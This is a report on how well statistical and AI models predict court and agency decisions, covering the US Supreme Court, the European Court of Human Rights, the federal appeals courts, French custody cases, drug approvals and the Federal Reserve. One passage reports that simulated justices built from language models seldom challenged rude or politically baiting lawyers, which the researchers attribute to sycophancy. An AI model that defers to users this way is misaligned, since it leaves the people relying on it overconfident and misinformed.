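The justices' positions on a left–right line cannot fully account for their votes in the tariff case, *Learning Resources v. Trump*, in which the Court held that Congress had not authorized the president's tariffs (WMRA, 2026). Roberts, Barrett and Gorsuch joined the three liberals, and Kavanaugh wrote the lead dissent (Fritze, *How the Supreme Court expanded Trump's power*). Isgur compares this with *Trump v. Illinois*, an emergency ruling from the same term that stopped the president from taking control of the Illinois National Guard. That vote was also 6–3 against the president, but Kavanaugh was in the majority and Gorsuch in dissent. The other seven justices voted the same way in both cases.

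A model that places the justices on a single line from left to right has to put Kavanaugh to the left of Gorsuch to fit the National Guard vote, but to his right to fit the tariff vote. It can't do both, so it has to treat one of the votes as random error. It would still get 17 of the 18 votes right, which is why a single line remains so useful. But it would miss a vote by one of the justices who most often decide close cases.

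The similar backgrounds of Gorsuch and Kavanaugh would not have helped a forecaster predict how often they split in close cases. They went to the same high school, clerked for the same justice in the same term and were appointed by the same president. Their Segal–Cover ideology scores are also close, at 0.11 and 0.07. Yet Isgur reports that they were on the same side in only half of the closely divided cases in 2025. Supreme Court Report found them on the same side in 85% of all OT2025 decisions, but that figure includes the many cases in which nobody dissented.

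### How much of the docket divides by ideology?

The Court decided 25 argued cases without a dissent in OT2025, just under 44% of the total. (The count of 23 unanimous rulings given earlier leaves out two cases in which some justices did not take part.) The rate was 42% in OT2024, and Fritze notes that the average over the past 20 years is 45%, so unanimity has been fairly steady.

The six Republican appointees outvoted the three Democratic appointees in 13 cases in October Term 2025 (OT2025), more than twice as many as the term before. KRDO reports five such cases in OT2022 and 11 in OT2023. These cases made up about 23% of the docket in OT2025, up from 9% in OT2024 and above the average of nearly 14% for the 2020 to 2024 terms.

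A forecaster who always predicted a party-line 6–3 would have named the exact line-up more than twice as often in OT2025 as in OT2024, without knowing any more about the cases. Even so, always predicting no dissents would have been right nearly twice as often. A model trained only on OT2024 would have predicted too few party-line votes in OT2025, and one trained on OT2025 may well predict too many in OT2026.

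Ideology matters a great deal when the Court divides. Thomas and Jackson agreed less than any other pair in October Term 2025, but by Supreme Court Report's count they were on the same side in 52% of decisions. Most of that agreement came from cases without a dissent. In the 32 cases with a dissent, they agreed only about five times.

But divided rulings don't always follow party lines. On a Court with six Republican and three Democratic appointees, a 5–4 ruling can't, and there were seven of those in OT2025. The most common line-up, in three of the seven, put Roberts and Kavanaugh with the liberals. Feldman told Swoyer (2026) that conservatives had split in close cases before, but usually not in the most politically charged ones. In OT2025 they split in several of those too, which makes it riskier to assume that a famous case will be decided along party lines.

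Ideology may predict votes better on the emergency docket. Vladeck reports that the justices divided consistently along ideological lines there in OT2025, as in every recent term. The National Guard ruling fits this pattern, since the dissenters were three of the Court's most conservative members, but it also shows that the conservative side doesn't always win when the justices divide ideologically.

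## How much do a court's own questions reveal about its ruling?

A justice's ideology is the same from one case to the next, so it doesn't help a forecaster much with a case that splits the conservatives or unites the Court. Oral argument gives evidence about the particular case from the people who will decide it.

Oral argument is also the last evidence the public gets before the ruling. According to *The Behavior of Federal Judges*, judges rarely discuss a case with one another before the conference that follows the argument, and at the conference each mostly states a view and a vote. A justice who wants to influence colleagues therefore has a reason to start at the argument, by asking hard questions of the lawyer she wants to lose.

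Jacobi and Sag (2019), in *The New Oral Argument*, studied 55 years of arguments and found that the justices now talk and interrupt far more than they used to, but don't ask more questions. The extra words are mostly conclusions and rebuttals of one another. The justices direct more of their questions and comments to the side they end up opposing. Justices in the minority do this too, which makes a simple count of remarks harder to interpret, because three dissenters can talk as much as the six justices in the majority.

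### Counting questions

John Roberts published the best-known count of the justices' questions in the *Journal of Supreme Court History* (2005), when he was a federal appeals judge about to become Chief Justice. He took 14 cases from the 1980 term and 14 from the 2003 term. The side that got more questions lost 24 of the 28 cases, or 86%.

With only 28 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 96%. Roberts also had no baseline. Feldman notes that petitioners have historically won at least 66% of cases, so a forecaster who always picked the petitioner could have expected to get 18 or 19 of the 28 right.

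Larger studies confirmed the pattern. In *Inferring the Winning Party in the Supreme Court*, Epstein, Landes and Posner (2010) used regression analysis and found that a side was less likely to win if it got more questions than its opponent, or longer ones.

A justice's questions can reveal a lot about that justice's vote. ABA Journal's *A Roberts Grilling Is Bad Sign* reports that the psychologist Lawrence Wrightsman examined 25 arguments in cases decided 5–4. In 23 of them, Chief Justice Roberts asked more questions of the side he voted against. On average, he asked 14.3 questions of lawyers who lost his vote and 3.6 of lawyers who won it.

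Bryce Dietrich, Ryan Enos and Maya Sen found in *Emotional Arousal Predicts Voting on the U.S. Supreme Court* (2019) that the pitch of the justices' voices in recordings of oral arguments also helped predict their votes. Most models work from transcripts, so they can't use pitch.

### From questions to forecasts

Oral argument has usually improved predictions of the winner by only a few percentage points over what was already known. CourtCast, a model by the data scientist Chris Nasrallah, used only the transcript, measuring how many words the justices spoke to each lawyer, the sentiment of those words and how often the justices interrupted. It got 70% of cases right, but petitioners had won 68% of cases under Chief Justice Roberts, according to ABA Journal's *Computer model uses SCOTUS arguments to predict outcomes*. Adam Liptak, who covered the Court for The New York Times, said that anyone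 could reach 70% by knowing that petitioners usually win and that the side with more questions usually loses.

Aaron Kaufman, Peter Kraft and Maya Sen (2019) did somewhat better by adding argument data to facts about each case. They used boosted decision trees. Unlike a random forest, a boosted model grows its trees one after another and trains each on the errors left by the earlier ones. If the first trees put the chance of reversal at 70% in a case that the Court affirmed, the next tree is trained to use the inputs to predict a downward correction, and the model adds part of that correction to its forecast.

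The boosted model predicted 74% of cases correctly for 2005 to 2015, about six points better than always predicting a win for the petitioner. But Kaufman and his co-authors assigned cases at random to the training and test sets, which Stiglitz warns can leak information between cases from the same term. The gain might be smaller if the model were tested only on cases decided after those it was trained on.

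### Training the same model without the argument

An ablation measures what one input contributes. The researcher removes the input from the data, retrains the model from scratch, and compares the two versions on the same test cases. Retraining matters because a model that learned to rely on an input will do badly when it is removed, even if other inputs could have replaced it.

Stiglitz did this with his fine-tuned Experience Model. Both versions had the lower court's decision and the briefs, but only one had the data from the oral argument. These are the results for OT2024, with counts that follow from the rates he reports:

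| | With argument | Without argument | Always reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases right, of 56 | 46 (82%) | 40 (71%) | 41 (73%) |
| Affirmances forecast | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| Affirmances forecast correctly | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Votes right, of 501 | 74% | 70% | 65% |

Without the oral argument, the model got one fewer case right than a forecaster who always said "reverse". It still had some skill at predicting votes, but it correctly predicted only 30% of the votes to affirm, compared with 61% when it had the argument. It also leaned more toward predicting votes to reverse. Stiglitz thinks this is because the justices' questions help the model identify which votes are likely to be unusual.

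If the result holds up, a party that consults the model before oral argument learns almost nothing about who will win beyond the Court's tendency to reverse. All of the model's advantage comes from information that becomes public late in the case, after the parties have paid for the briefs.

The full model predicted six more cases correctly than the version without argument summaries. The two versions disagreed in six to 16 cases, and depending on that number, luck alone would produce a lead this large between one time in 64 and one time in ten. The comparison could also overstate the value of argument if the language models that summarized the documents had been trained on some of the rulings, because removing the argument summaries would also remove any information about the rulings that had leaked into them.

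The ablation also doesn't show whether argument changes the justices' minds, because questions would help the model just as much if they only revealed views the justices had already settled on.

### Whose questions help?

The gains varied widely by justice. Accuracy rose by ten points or more for Sotomayor, Jackson and Gorsuch, and modestly for Roberts and Kagan. For Kavanaugh, Barrett, Thomas and Alito, argument data made almost no difference, and for some of them it slightly reduced accuracy.

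Stiglitz offers two explanations. Some justices may reveal their views more openly at argument. He thinks this fits Sotomayor and Jackson, because the model without argument data predicted their votes about as well as those of most of their colleagues. Other justices may have views that the case documents don't capture. That fits Gorsuch, since without argument data the model predicted his votes correctly only about 55% of the time, no better than always predicting that he would vote to reverse.

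The number of questions a justice asks can't explain the pattern by itself. Thomas asked few questions for much of his time on the Court, but the model could use his colleagues' questions. According to the model, for instance, he tends to vote to reverse when Sotomayor is critical of the respondent. Roberts's questions tracked his votes closely in the 5–4 cases Wrightsman studied, yet they improved the model's predictions only modestly, perhaps because the other inputs already predicted most of his votes.

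Ten points is only five or six votes per justice, so the order of the justices could easily change in another term. The weak results for Kavanaugh and Barrett matter most, because their votes often decide close cases.

Oral argument data raised the accuracy of vote predictions in criminal procedure, due process, First Amendment and union cases, but made no difference or slightly lowered it in economic and civil rights cases.

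### When the argument points the wrong way

Feldman made a broader comparison for OT2025, covering 56 signed decisions and 495 votes. He tested several ways of reading an oral argument, including the words and speaking turns directed at each side and measures specific to each justice. He compared these with Martin–Quinn scores, which place the justices on a left–right line, with models that combine ideology and argument, and with always picking the petitioner. Because he tested every method on the same cases, his comparison has the baselines that Roberts's count lacked. Only his subscribers can see how the methods scored, but his main example of a misleading argument, the geofence case *Chatrie v. United States*, is public.

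After a man robbed a Virginia credit union in 2019, police got a warrant ordering Google to hand over phone location records in three steps. Google first gave them anonymous data on 19 phones near the scene, then wider data on nine of those, and finally the names of three users, including Okello Chatrie. When he appealed, 14 of the 15 judges on the Fourth Circuit voted to allow the evidence, though they split evenly on whether obtaining the records was a search.

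At the argument in April 2026, the justices "seemed inclined" to let police use such warrants, the Associated Press reported in Newsday (2026). Stateline took the same view in *U.S. Supreme Court weighs how far police investigations can go* (2026), but Totenberg's *Privacy and law enforcement clash* (2026) described the Court as divided. The Associated Press thought the Court might uphold the warrant without deciding whether there had been a search.

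The Court did nearly the reverse. Six justices held that there had been a search, and the Court left the Fourth Circuit to decide whether the warrant was valid. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026), Kagan wrote the opinion, joined by Roberts, Sotomayor, Kavanaugh and Jackson. Gorsuch agreed with the result for his own reasons, and Alito, Thomas and Barrett dissented. Stanford law professor Orin Kerr called the decision "a surprising opinion" in Stanford Law School's *Stanford's Orin Kerr on Court's Decision Requiring Warrant for Google Location Data*.

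The reporters were wrong about the winner and about which question the Court would answer. But they may yet be right about geofence warrants, since the ruling didn't forbid them. One remark they relied on shows how hard it is to interpret a single question. Responding to the complaint that the warrant was too general, Sotomayor said, "This isn't that. It identifies a place, a crime, a timeframe." She later joined an opinion by Jackson that found the second and third steps of the warrant too loose. Her remark is consistent with that opinion if she meant only the first step.

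### Scoring the three AI forecasts

The three legal AI products described earlier used the briefs and the argument transcript to forecast a reversal in *Chatrie*. National Law Review's *Can Legal AI Platforms Predict U.S. Supreme Court Decisions?* (2026) published their answers on June 17, twelve days before the ruling, so the ruling could not have influenced them.

In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court vacated the Fourth Circuit's judgment rather than reversing it, and sent the case back. Most forecasting studies count a vacated judgment as a reversal, so all three products predicted the direction correctly.

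The three products each predicted eight of the nine votes correctly, though all of them got the margin wrong. Two forecast 5–4 and erred only in placing Kavanaugh in dissent. The third forecast 7–2 and erred only in placing Barrett in the majority. A forecaster who expected every justice to vote to reverse would have gotten six votes right. Kavanaugh and Barrett are two of the justices whose votes the Experience Model predicted no better with argument data.

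The products were worst at predicting the grounds for the ruling. They expected the Court to require more supervision by a judge over the second and third steps, but the majority left that question for the Fourth Circuit, and only Jackson and Sotomayor reached it. All three products did correctly predict that Gorsuch would rely on property rights. Although all three forecasts count as correct, they would have misled a police department that wanted to know whether its next geofence warrant would be valid.

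Each product was also run only once, with one prompt that asked for many things at once, including a full majority opinion.

### Does the argument foretell the reasoning?

Oral argument may be a better guide to a court's reasons than to who wins. *When the Transcript Predicts the Opinion*, from Feldman's newsletter Legalytics, scores how closely the argument and the opinion match in 57 cases from October Term 2025. The score rises when the opinion uses tests and distinctions that came up at argument, and falls when the opinion brings in new reasoning. The average was 88.55 out of 100, and 50 of the cases scored at least 85.

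*Abouammo v. United States* scored 92.3. A man had falsified a document in Seattle to obstruct investigators in San Francisco, and the Court had to decide where the government could try him. The justices kept asking which part of his conduct the statute treated as essential. The Court held that it was the falsifying, so the trial belonged in Seattle.

Narrow cases like this one tended to score higher than cases about presidential power or immigration. But the scores are weak evidence that anyone could have forecast the reasoning, because they come from comparing the transcript with an opinion already written. An hour or more of questions covers many grounds, and with hindsight it is easy to find the one the Court chose. *Chatrie* scored 87.8, close to the average, even though experienced reporters at the argument expected something else.

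### Simulating the questions before the argument

If a court's questions help predict its ruling, a forecaster might want them before the argument. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can produce such questions, mainly to help lawyers practice. For 62 cases argued in the first half of 2024, the models received the facts, the legal question and the conversation so far, and had to write what a named justice would say next. Some versions could also search the case files and look up the justice's voting record.

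The simulated remarks looked realistic. When people chose between two possible remarks, the best simulator won 55.6% of its comparisons, counting ties as half, and the justices' real remarks won 41.1%. Zhang and colleagues point out that real justices also make dull remarks about procedure, while the models had instructions to probe the argument every time.

The simulators matched the substance less well. Five of the eight touched on more than 60% of the legal issues in the real arguments, but the best covered only 41% of them in full. They also relied on a few types of question. *Facts & Fictions*, a shorter account of the study by Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues, adds that the simulators almost never posed hypothetical cases, which real justices often use to test how far a rule would go.

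The simulated justices also often failed to object to behavior that any real justice would challenge. The researchers rewrote some of the lawyers' answers to make the lawyer rude, have him bait the justice politically, or have him start arguing for the other side. The best simulators objected to the rudeness less than 40% of the time and to each of the other two less than 10%. The researchers attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of models trained on human approval to go along with the user. A lawyer who practiced only with such a model could become overconfident.

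Neal Katyal, who argued against the tariffs in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, has said that Harvey, one of the three products in the *Chatrie* test, predicted the outlines of his argument. Blackman objected that many of Harvey's questions matched the real ones only in topic. In the study, the simulators covered topics well but details poorly, which supports both men's claims.

Simulated questions wouldn't give a forecaster early evidence of the votes. In a real argument, that evidence comes from how differently a justice treats the two sides, and the study didn't test whether the simulators reproduce that difference. The simulators' questions were more combative overall than the real ones, partly because the simulators challenged the lawyer at every turn. Simulated questions also come from the same documents and voting records that a forecasting model already has, so they can't reveal that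 a justice changed her mind while reading the briefs, as a real question sometimes does.

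## Do the results hold for other courts?

Unlike the US Supreme Court, most courts have to take the cases that reach them and divide the work among panels of judges, so both the methods and the baseline may need to change.

### Counting words at the European Court of Human Rights

The European Court of Human Rights, in Strasbourg, decides whether states have broken the European Convention on Human Rights, mostly on complaints from individuals. In 2015 it rejected about 83,700 applications at an early stage and issued 891 judgments on the merits. The Court usually finds a violation in the cases that reach judgment, so a model's accuracy there should be compared with that of always predicting a violation.

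Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, tried to predict outcomes from text alone. They collected 584 cases, of which 250 were about torture and inhuman treatment, 80 about fair trials and 254 about private and family life. For each subject they chose equal numbers of violations and non-violations, so random guessing would be right half the time. Their best model was right 79% of the time.

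The model works by counting words. For each subject, Aletras and colleagues listed the 2,000 most frequent sequences of one to four words and measured how often each one appeared in each case. That turns a case into 2,000 numbers, x₁ to x₂₀₀₀. A linear support vector machine, a standard classification algorithm, learns a weight for each sequence and computes

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀₀₀x₂₀₀₀ + b

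A positive score means "violation". Many sets of weights could separate the training cases. The algorithm looks for the set that leaves the widest gap between the two groups, so a new case that differs a little from an old one should still fall on the right side.

Suppose "unenforced judgment" has a weight of 3, "life sentence" has a weight of −2, and nothing else counts. A case in which the first phrase appears twice and the second once scores 4, so the prediction is a violation. If the first appears once and the second three times, the score is −3 and the prediction is no violation.

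Aletras and colleagues also grouped sequences that tend to appear in the same cases into 30 topics per subject. The 79% comes from combining these topics with the Court's account of the facts. Some of the learned weights would make sense to a lawyer. Text about long prison sentences made the model less likely to predict a violation of the ban on inhuman treatment, and text about states failing to carry out their own courts' judgments made it more likely to predict a violation of the right to a fair trial. But the model can't follow an argument, and most of its errors were cases whose wording resembled that of cases with the opposite outcome.

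### Facts written with the judgment

All of this text came from the judgments themselves. Aletras and colleagues removed the part that announces the outcome, but the Court wrote the rest too. The section describing the circumstances of the case was the most useful, giving 76% accuracy by itself, against 62% for the section on legal arguments. The researchers took this as some support for legal realism, the view that judges respond mainly to the facts of a case and less to legal rules.

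A less interesting explanation is leakage. A court that has decided that the police beat a prisoner has reason to describe the injuries in detail, and a court that has decided otherwise may dwell on the medical report that found none. A model could learn to detect that emphasis.

Aletras and colleagues acknowledge the problem and give reasons to think it is small. The Court mostly adopts the facts that national courts have found, it has to appear impartial, and the parties seldom dispute its summary. These are good reasons to doubt that the Court distorts the facts badly, but they are less reassuring when a model counts words, since small differences in emphasis could be enough for it to predict the ruling.

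The low score for legal arguments is also hard to interpret. Aletras and colleagues report that 360 of the 584 cases had no legal arguments section, and explain that the Court had declared those cases inadmissible, which counts as no violation. But only 292 of the cases were non-violations, so inadmissibility can't explain all the missing sections. If many of the non-violations were inadmissibility decisions, the model may also have learned to recognize that type of document.

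### Identifying, categorizing and forecasting

*Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions* (2022), by Masha Medvedeva, Martijn Wieling and Michel Vols, separates three tasks that researchers have all called prediction.

- **Identifying** an outcome means finding it in a text that states it. In *Palau-Martinez v. France* (2003), the Court's reasoning says that it "has found a violation of Articles 8 and 14". A program that finds this sentence is useful for sorting an archive, but it predicts nothing.
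- **Categorizing** a judgment means working out its outcome from the rest of its text, as Aletras and colleagues did.
- **Forecasting** means using only what existed before the ruling. When the Strasbourg court takes an application forward, it sends the accused government a summary of the facts as the applicant tells them, often years before it rules. A model that used only that summary would be forecasting.

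A model meant to predict rulings can instead identify the outcome from the wording of the ruling itself. *The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) discusses a model that reached 98.6% accuracy on rulings of France's highest civil and criminal court, the Cour de cassation. That court typically introduces the appellant's argument with "alors selon le moyen que" when it rejects an appeal and with "alors que" when it overturns the lower court. A model can therefore get nearly every case right by checking for the words "selon le moyen".

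Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, surveyed more than 150 papers and found that only about 7%, roughly ten, predicted court decisions as they had set out to do. Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues, in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*, attribute the shortage of real forecasts to a lack of data. Courts publish their judgments but usually not the applications and briefs. The US Supreme Court is a rare exception, since anyone can read the briefs and the argument transcript before it rules.

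### Later cases from earlier ones

In 2020 Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling repeated the Strasbourg experiment with far more cases. They left out the Court's legal reasoning, which sometimes reveals the result, and averaged 75% accuracy across nine articles of the Convention, again on balanced sets. They reached 77% on 1,942 cases under the three articles that Aletras and colleagues studied.

They then trained the model only on older cases and tested it on newer ones. They used cases up to 2013 to predict those of 2014–2015 and 2016–2017, and cases up to 2005 to predict those of 2016–2017. Average accuracy fell to between 58% and 68%. Having fewer training cases doesn't explain the drop for the models trained up to 2013, because a model trained on equally few cases from all years did almost as well as the original. The law and the disputes had changed. The right to private life covers correspondence,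 for example, and people correspond very differently now than they did 40 years ago. The drop for the model trained up to 2005 is harder to interpret, because stopping at 2005 also cut the training data by half or more.

These lower figures aren't forecasts either, because the facts still came from the finished judgments. They also come from balanced sets, with equal numbers of violations and non-violations. Of the admissible cases about the right to an effective remedy that Medvedeva's team first collected, 1,230 ended in a violation and 170 did not. Always predicting a violation would be right for 88% of those cases, while a model that is right about 75% of the time on each group would be right for about 75% overall.

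The team also tried a model that used only the judges' surnames, and it was right 65% of the time. They concluded that the judges in the Chamber, usually a panel of seven, influence the decision to a large extent. But the judge from the accused state always sits on the case, so the country and roughly when the case was heard can also be inferred from the names. A model could learn that cases against a particular state usually end in a violation without learning anything about how any judge thinks.

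### A reasoning model on 30 free-speech cases

Language models can follow an argument, which methods based on word counts can't. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on recent Strasbourg cases about freedom of expression in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026). The model received the facts and the relevant national law from each judgment, decided whether there had been a violation, and explained why. Raina and colleagues collected 30 cases and scored the model on 22.

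They tried three prompts. One gave little guidance, one set out the Court's test step by step as a legal expert had written it, and one made the model work out the steps from the Court's official guide. Three senior law students, supervised by an expert, then compared the model's reasoning with the Court's and rated how thorough it was on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Prompt | Cases right, of 22 | Thoroughness |
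|---|---|---|
| Little guidance | 18 (82%) | 3.95 |
| The Court's guide | 17 (77%) | 4.22 |
| Expert's steps | 17 (77%) | 4.45 |
| Always "violation" | 17 (77%) | – |

The model beat the baseline by one case at best. Its reasoning improved when the prompt described the test, but its predictions did not. Explanations for correct predictions had an average rating of 4.27 and those for wrong predictions 4.20, so a reader couldn't have used the quality of the explanation to tell which predictions to trust.

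The model also had help that a forecaster would lack. Besides the court-written facts, it received a list of the precedents the Court cited in its reasoning, and about half of the cases could have been in its training text, which ran to the end of August 2025. Even so, it did no better than always answering "violation", though 22 cases are too few to rule out modest skill.

Raina and colleagues call the model's analyses "structurally complete but substantively shallow". Ratings above 4 seem high for shallow work, and the criticism rests more on their close reading of individual cases. In *Tergek v. Türkiye*, about printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner, the model wrote that the facts strongly suggested the restriction was unlawful. That should have settled the case as a violation, but the model went on to the next step without reaching a conclusion. The Court accepted that the restriction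 was lawful, partly because the two sides agreed that it was. It then found the restriction proportionate because prison staff couldn't reasonably check large numbers of photocopies for hidden messages, a practical point the model missed.

### Three judges from a larger bench

Stiglitz suggested testing forecasts on the US Courts of Appeals because they decide tens of thousands of cases a year. With no other information about a case, the best forecast is that these courts will affirm, whereas the Supreme Court is more likely to reverse. A party that loses in a federal trial court can generally appeal without asking permission, so the appeals courts hear many cases in which the lower court was plainly right. In about 23,000 published decisions from 1925 to 2002 labeled by human coders, the side defending the lower court's ruling won 60% and the side appealing won 28%, while the rest had mixed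 or procedural outcomes.

These courts normally assign each case to a panel of three judges, drawn more or less at random from the circuit. A judge's vote depends partly on who the other two are, which political scientists call a panel effect. A Democratic appointee votes for the liberal side less often when sitting with two Republican appointees than with two other Democratic appointees. The judge may have been persuaded, or may see little point in writing a dissent that won't change the outcome. Because the assignment is close to random, the difference is unlikely to come from the kind of cases each panel gets.

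Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec (2026), in *Appealing to Large-Language-Model-as-Judge*, measured panel effects across all of the roughly 440,000 opinions the circuits published from 1892 to 2025. They had a language model, Qwen3, label every opinion in a week for about $3,000. The model recorded the subject, which side had which interest and who won, and a fixed table converted these into a liberal or conservative label. A taxpayer's win against the government, for example, counts as conservative. This avoided asking the model directly whether a ruling was liberal, a question models answer inconsistently. The labels matched those of human coders about 80% of the time.

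Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec call a vote aligned if a Democratic appointee votes for the liberal side or a Republican appointee for the conservative side. These are their estimates for the whole period:

| The judge sits with | Aligned votes |
|---|---|
| Two appointees of the same party | 56.6% |
| One from each party | 54.3% |
| Two appointees of the other party | 51.8% |

So a forecaster who knew only a judge's party and the ideological direction of each side would have done little better than a coin toss. But these results are averages over time. Before 1960, judges cast aligned votes about half the time whoever they sat with, and both the alignment and the gaps between panels have grown since then. Errors in the labels also make the effects look smaller. If 18% of the labels are wrong at random, the measured gaps are about a third too small.

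Dissents are also rare, appearing in only about 8% of the three-judge cases, compared with more than half of the Supreme Court's argued cases. When a panel rules against the side a judge's party would favor, that judge dissents about 2% of the time if both colleagues are from the judge's own party and about 5% of the time if both are from the other party. In these courts, predicting individual votes therefore adds little to predicting the panel's decision.

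The party makeup of a panel affects who wins. Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec looked at cases since 1971 in which one side was clearly weaker, such as an individual against a company. The weaker side won least often before panels of three Republican appointees. It won 2.4 percentage points more often when the panel had one Democratic appointee, 6.0 points more often when it had two and 10.8 points more often when it had three. The pattern largely disappeared in cases where a win for the weaker side counted as conservative, such as tax cases, although that result was less certain after they corrected for labeling errors.

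A litigant who doesn't yet know the panel has to average over the possible ones. If a circuit has seven Democratic and five Republican appointees, a random panel of three will be all Democratic appointees 16% of the time, two to one Democratic 48%, two to one Republican 32% and all Republican 5%. By the figures above, the weaker side's chances before the draw are 5.4 points better than with three Republican appointees. Learning the panel changes the forecast by at most about five points in either direction. That is an average over all kinds of cases, and the change could be much larger in a case about abortion or guns.

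The database describes past rulings but does not forecast new ones. A forecasting model could learn from its record of outcomes, which is far larger than the Supreme Court's, but would need to get the facts of each case from another source. Anything the language model extracted from an opinion has the same defect as the facts from Strasbourg, because the judges wrote the opinion to explain a decision they had already made.

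### One model per judge

Political party is a crude description of a judge, and a model might do better by learning each judge's habits. Zambrano tested this on French child-custody appeals, where judges have a lot of freedom because the law lists factors to consider but doesn't rank them. The data covered 18,937 rulings, one per child, in 10,306 cases. The child went to live with the mother in 67% of rulings, with the father in 22%, and alternately with each parent in 10%.

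A language model extracted the facts of each case, such as each parent's requests, any record of abuse and how far apart the parents lived. Zambrano then trained a specialist model for each of the 13 presiding judges with the most rulings, using roughly 250 to 660 rulings per judge. He also trained one general model on about 9,600 rulings by all the other judges. French law forbids using judges' names to analyze or predict their decisions, so Zambrano replaced the names with ordinary French words and kept the real names separate from the outcomes.

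The table compares each specialist with the general model on the specialist's own judge. The score is the F1 averaged over the three outcomes, so rare outcomes count as much as common ones.

| Algorithm | Specialist ahead | Average lead, F1 points |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 13 of 13 judges | 5.3 |
| Boosted trees | 9 of 13 judges | 2.9 |
| Support vector machine | 9 of 13 judges | 5.8 |

The specialists outperformed the general model more often than not with much less data, which is fairly good evidence that each judge's cases are distinctive in some way. The headline result is weaker because Zambrano compares the best specialist's F1 of 92.85% with the general model's 82.63%, and those scores come from different algorithms and different cases. The 92.85% also comes from only 63 test rulings by one judge. In a second run with a different balance of training examples, that judge's specialist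 scored 86.5%, below the general model's 88.6% on the same 63 rulings.

The differences between judges could also reflect their courts, since a judge's rulings mostly come from one city. Two of the 13 judges sat only in Lyon and two only in Caen, which allows a rough check. In 11 of 12 comparisons, the model trained on a judge's own rulings beat the model trained on the rulings of the colleague from the same court. This suggests that the differences come from the judges themselves, although the test sets are small.

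Siblings are a more serious problem. The average case involved nearly two children, and children in one family often get the same arrangement. Zambrano held back 20% of each judge's rulings for testing. If a brother's ruling was in the training set and his sister's was in the test set, the specialist had in effect been trained on the answer. The general model did not have that advantage on these 13 judges' cases, so siblings could account for part of the specialists' lead.

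Zambrano chose facts that the parties would have known in advance, but the language model extracted them from the finished rulings. One of those facts, whether a father counts as a fit parent, is close to what the judge had to decide. The test also mixed cases from different years. A specialist trained only on a judge's earlier rulings might be less accurate on later ones, as the Strasbourg models were.

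## Can the decisions of regulators and agencies be predicted the same way?

Government agencies make many of the decisions that people most want to forecast, such as whether to approve a drug, grant a patent, change interest rates or let an asylum seeker stay. An agency can work much like a court, with hearings, evidence and written rules. But it also carries out the policy of whoever is in charge, and new leaders can change that policy within months.

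The US immigration courts have features of both courts and agencies. Their judges hear evidence and rule on individual claims, but they work for the Department of Justice. The Attorney General appoints them and can override the board that hears appeals from their rulings. The table compares them with the Supreme Court and the Federal Reserve committee that sets US interest rates.

| | Supreme Court | Immigration courts | Federal Reserve committee |
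|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Nine justices together | One judge | Twelve members together |
| How often | 55 to 60 argued cases a year | Nearly 974,000 cases in fiscal 2026 | Usually eight meetings a year |
| Chooses its cases | Yes | No | Has no cases, meets on a schedule |
| What outsiders see | Briefs, arguments and full opinions | Outcomes and basic facts, but not the evidence | A short statement at once, staff forecasts five years later |
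| Turnover | Rare | 38% of judges left in two years | Some voting members change every year |

The caseload figure comes from EOIR (2026), the Justice Department office that runs the immigration courts. Only a fraction of those cases were asylum rulings, but a model of asylum decisions can still learn from hundreds of thousands of cases, while the 2002 Supreme Court model was trained on 628. However, the public data leave out the applicant's story and the evidence for it, so the model can't tell a strong claim from a weak one.

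### Drug approvals

Lo, Siah and Wong (2017), in *Machine Learning with Statistical Imputation for Predicting Drug Approvals*, tried to predict which experimental drugs would win approval. They used several thousand drug-disease pairs from 2003 to 2015, with more than 140 facts about each drug and its clinical trials. Many facts were missing, so they filled the gaps with statistical estimates instead of discarding incomplete records.

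Most experimental drugs fail, so a forecaster who always predicted failure would usually be right. Researchers therefore often report the AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. *Predicting drug approvals* (Siah, Kelley and colleagues, 2021) reports that two teams in a later contest at the drug company Novartis reached 0.88 and 0.84, compared with 0.78 for the MIT model they were trying to beat.

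These models mostly forecast whether a drug will succeed, not how the regulator will judge it. Trial results and the sponsoring company's track record were among the strongest predictors, and companies abandon many drugs before they ever apply for approval. MIT Sloan's *Using data science to forecast clinical trial outcomes* (2019) describes the work as predicting the results of trials. The models' high scores reflect well on the regulator because they suggest that approval depends on the evidence, but they don't show how the agency would treat a borderline application.

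### A committee that usually does nothing

The Federal Reserve's committee leaves its interest rate unchanged at about two-thirds of its meetings. Kazinnik and Sinclair (2026), in *FOMC In Silico*, simulated 218 of its meetings, from February 2000 to June 2026. The language model GPT-4o played all twelve voting members, using their biographies, the economic data available at the time, and the rate and statement from the previous meeting. Each simulated member recommended a rate. The members then discussed the economy and their preferred rates, and voted on the simulated chair's proposal. If a majority dissented, the median of the members' preferred rates became the decision.

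| Forecast | Direction right (rise, cut or hold) | Average miss, in hundredths of a point |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated committee | 91% | 8.3 |
| Same opinions, combined by formula without discussion | 93% | 7.5 |
| Always "no change" | 66% | 12.6 |
| Taylor rule, a formula based on economic conditions | 28% | 39.6 |

The simulated members' discussion added nothing to the forecast. Their first opinions, which drew on the economic data, the current rate and each member's known leanings, already contained the predictive information.

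Memory could also explain some of the success. When Kazinnik and Sinclair asked GPT-4o to recall past decisions, it could state the rate change for 97% of the meetings. They argue that the simulation didn't rely on this, because its average error was similar before the model's training cutoff in October 2023 (8.2 hundredths of a percentage point) and after it (9.1). They also point out that the model could recall the outcomes of nine of the ten meetings where the simulation's errors were largest.

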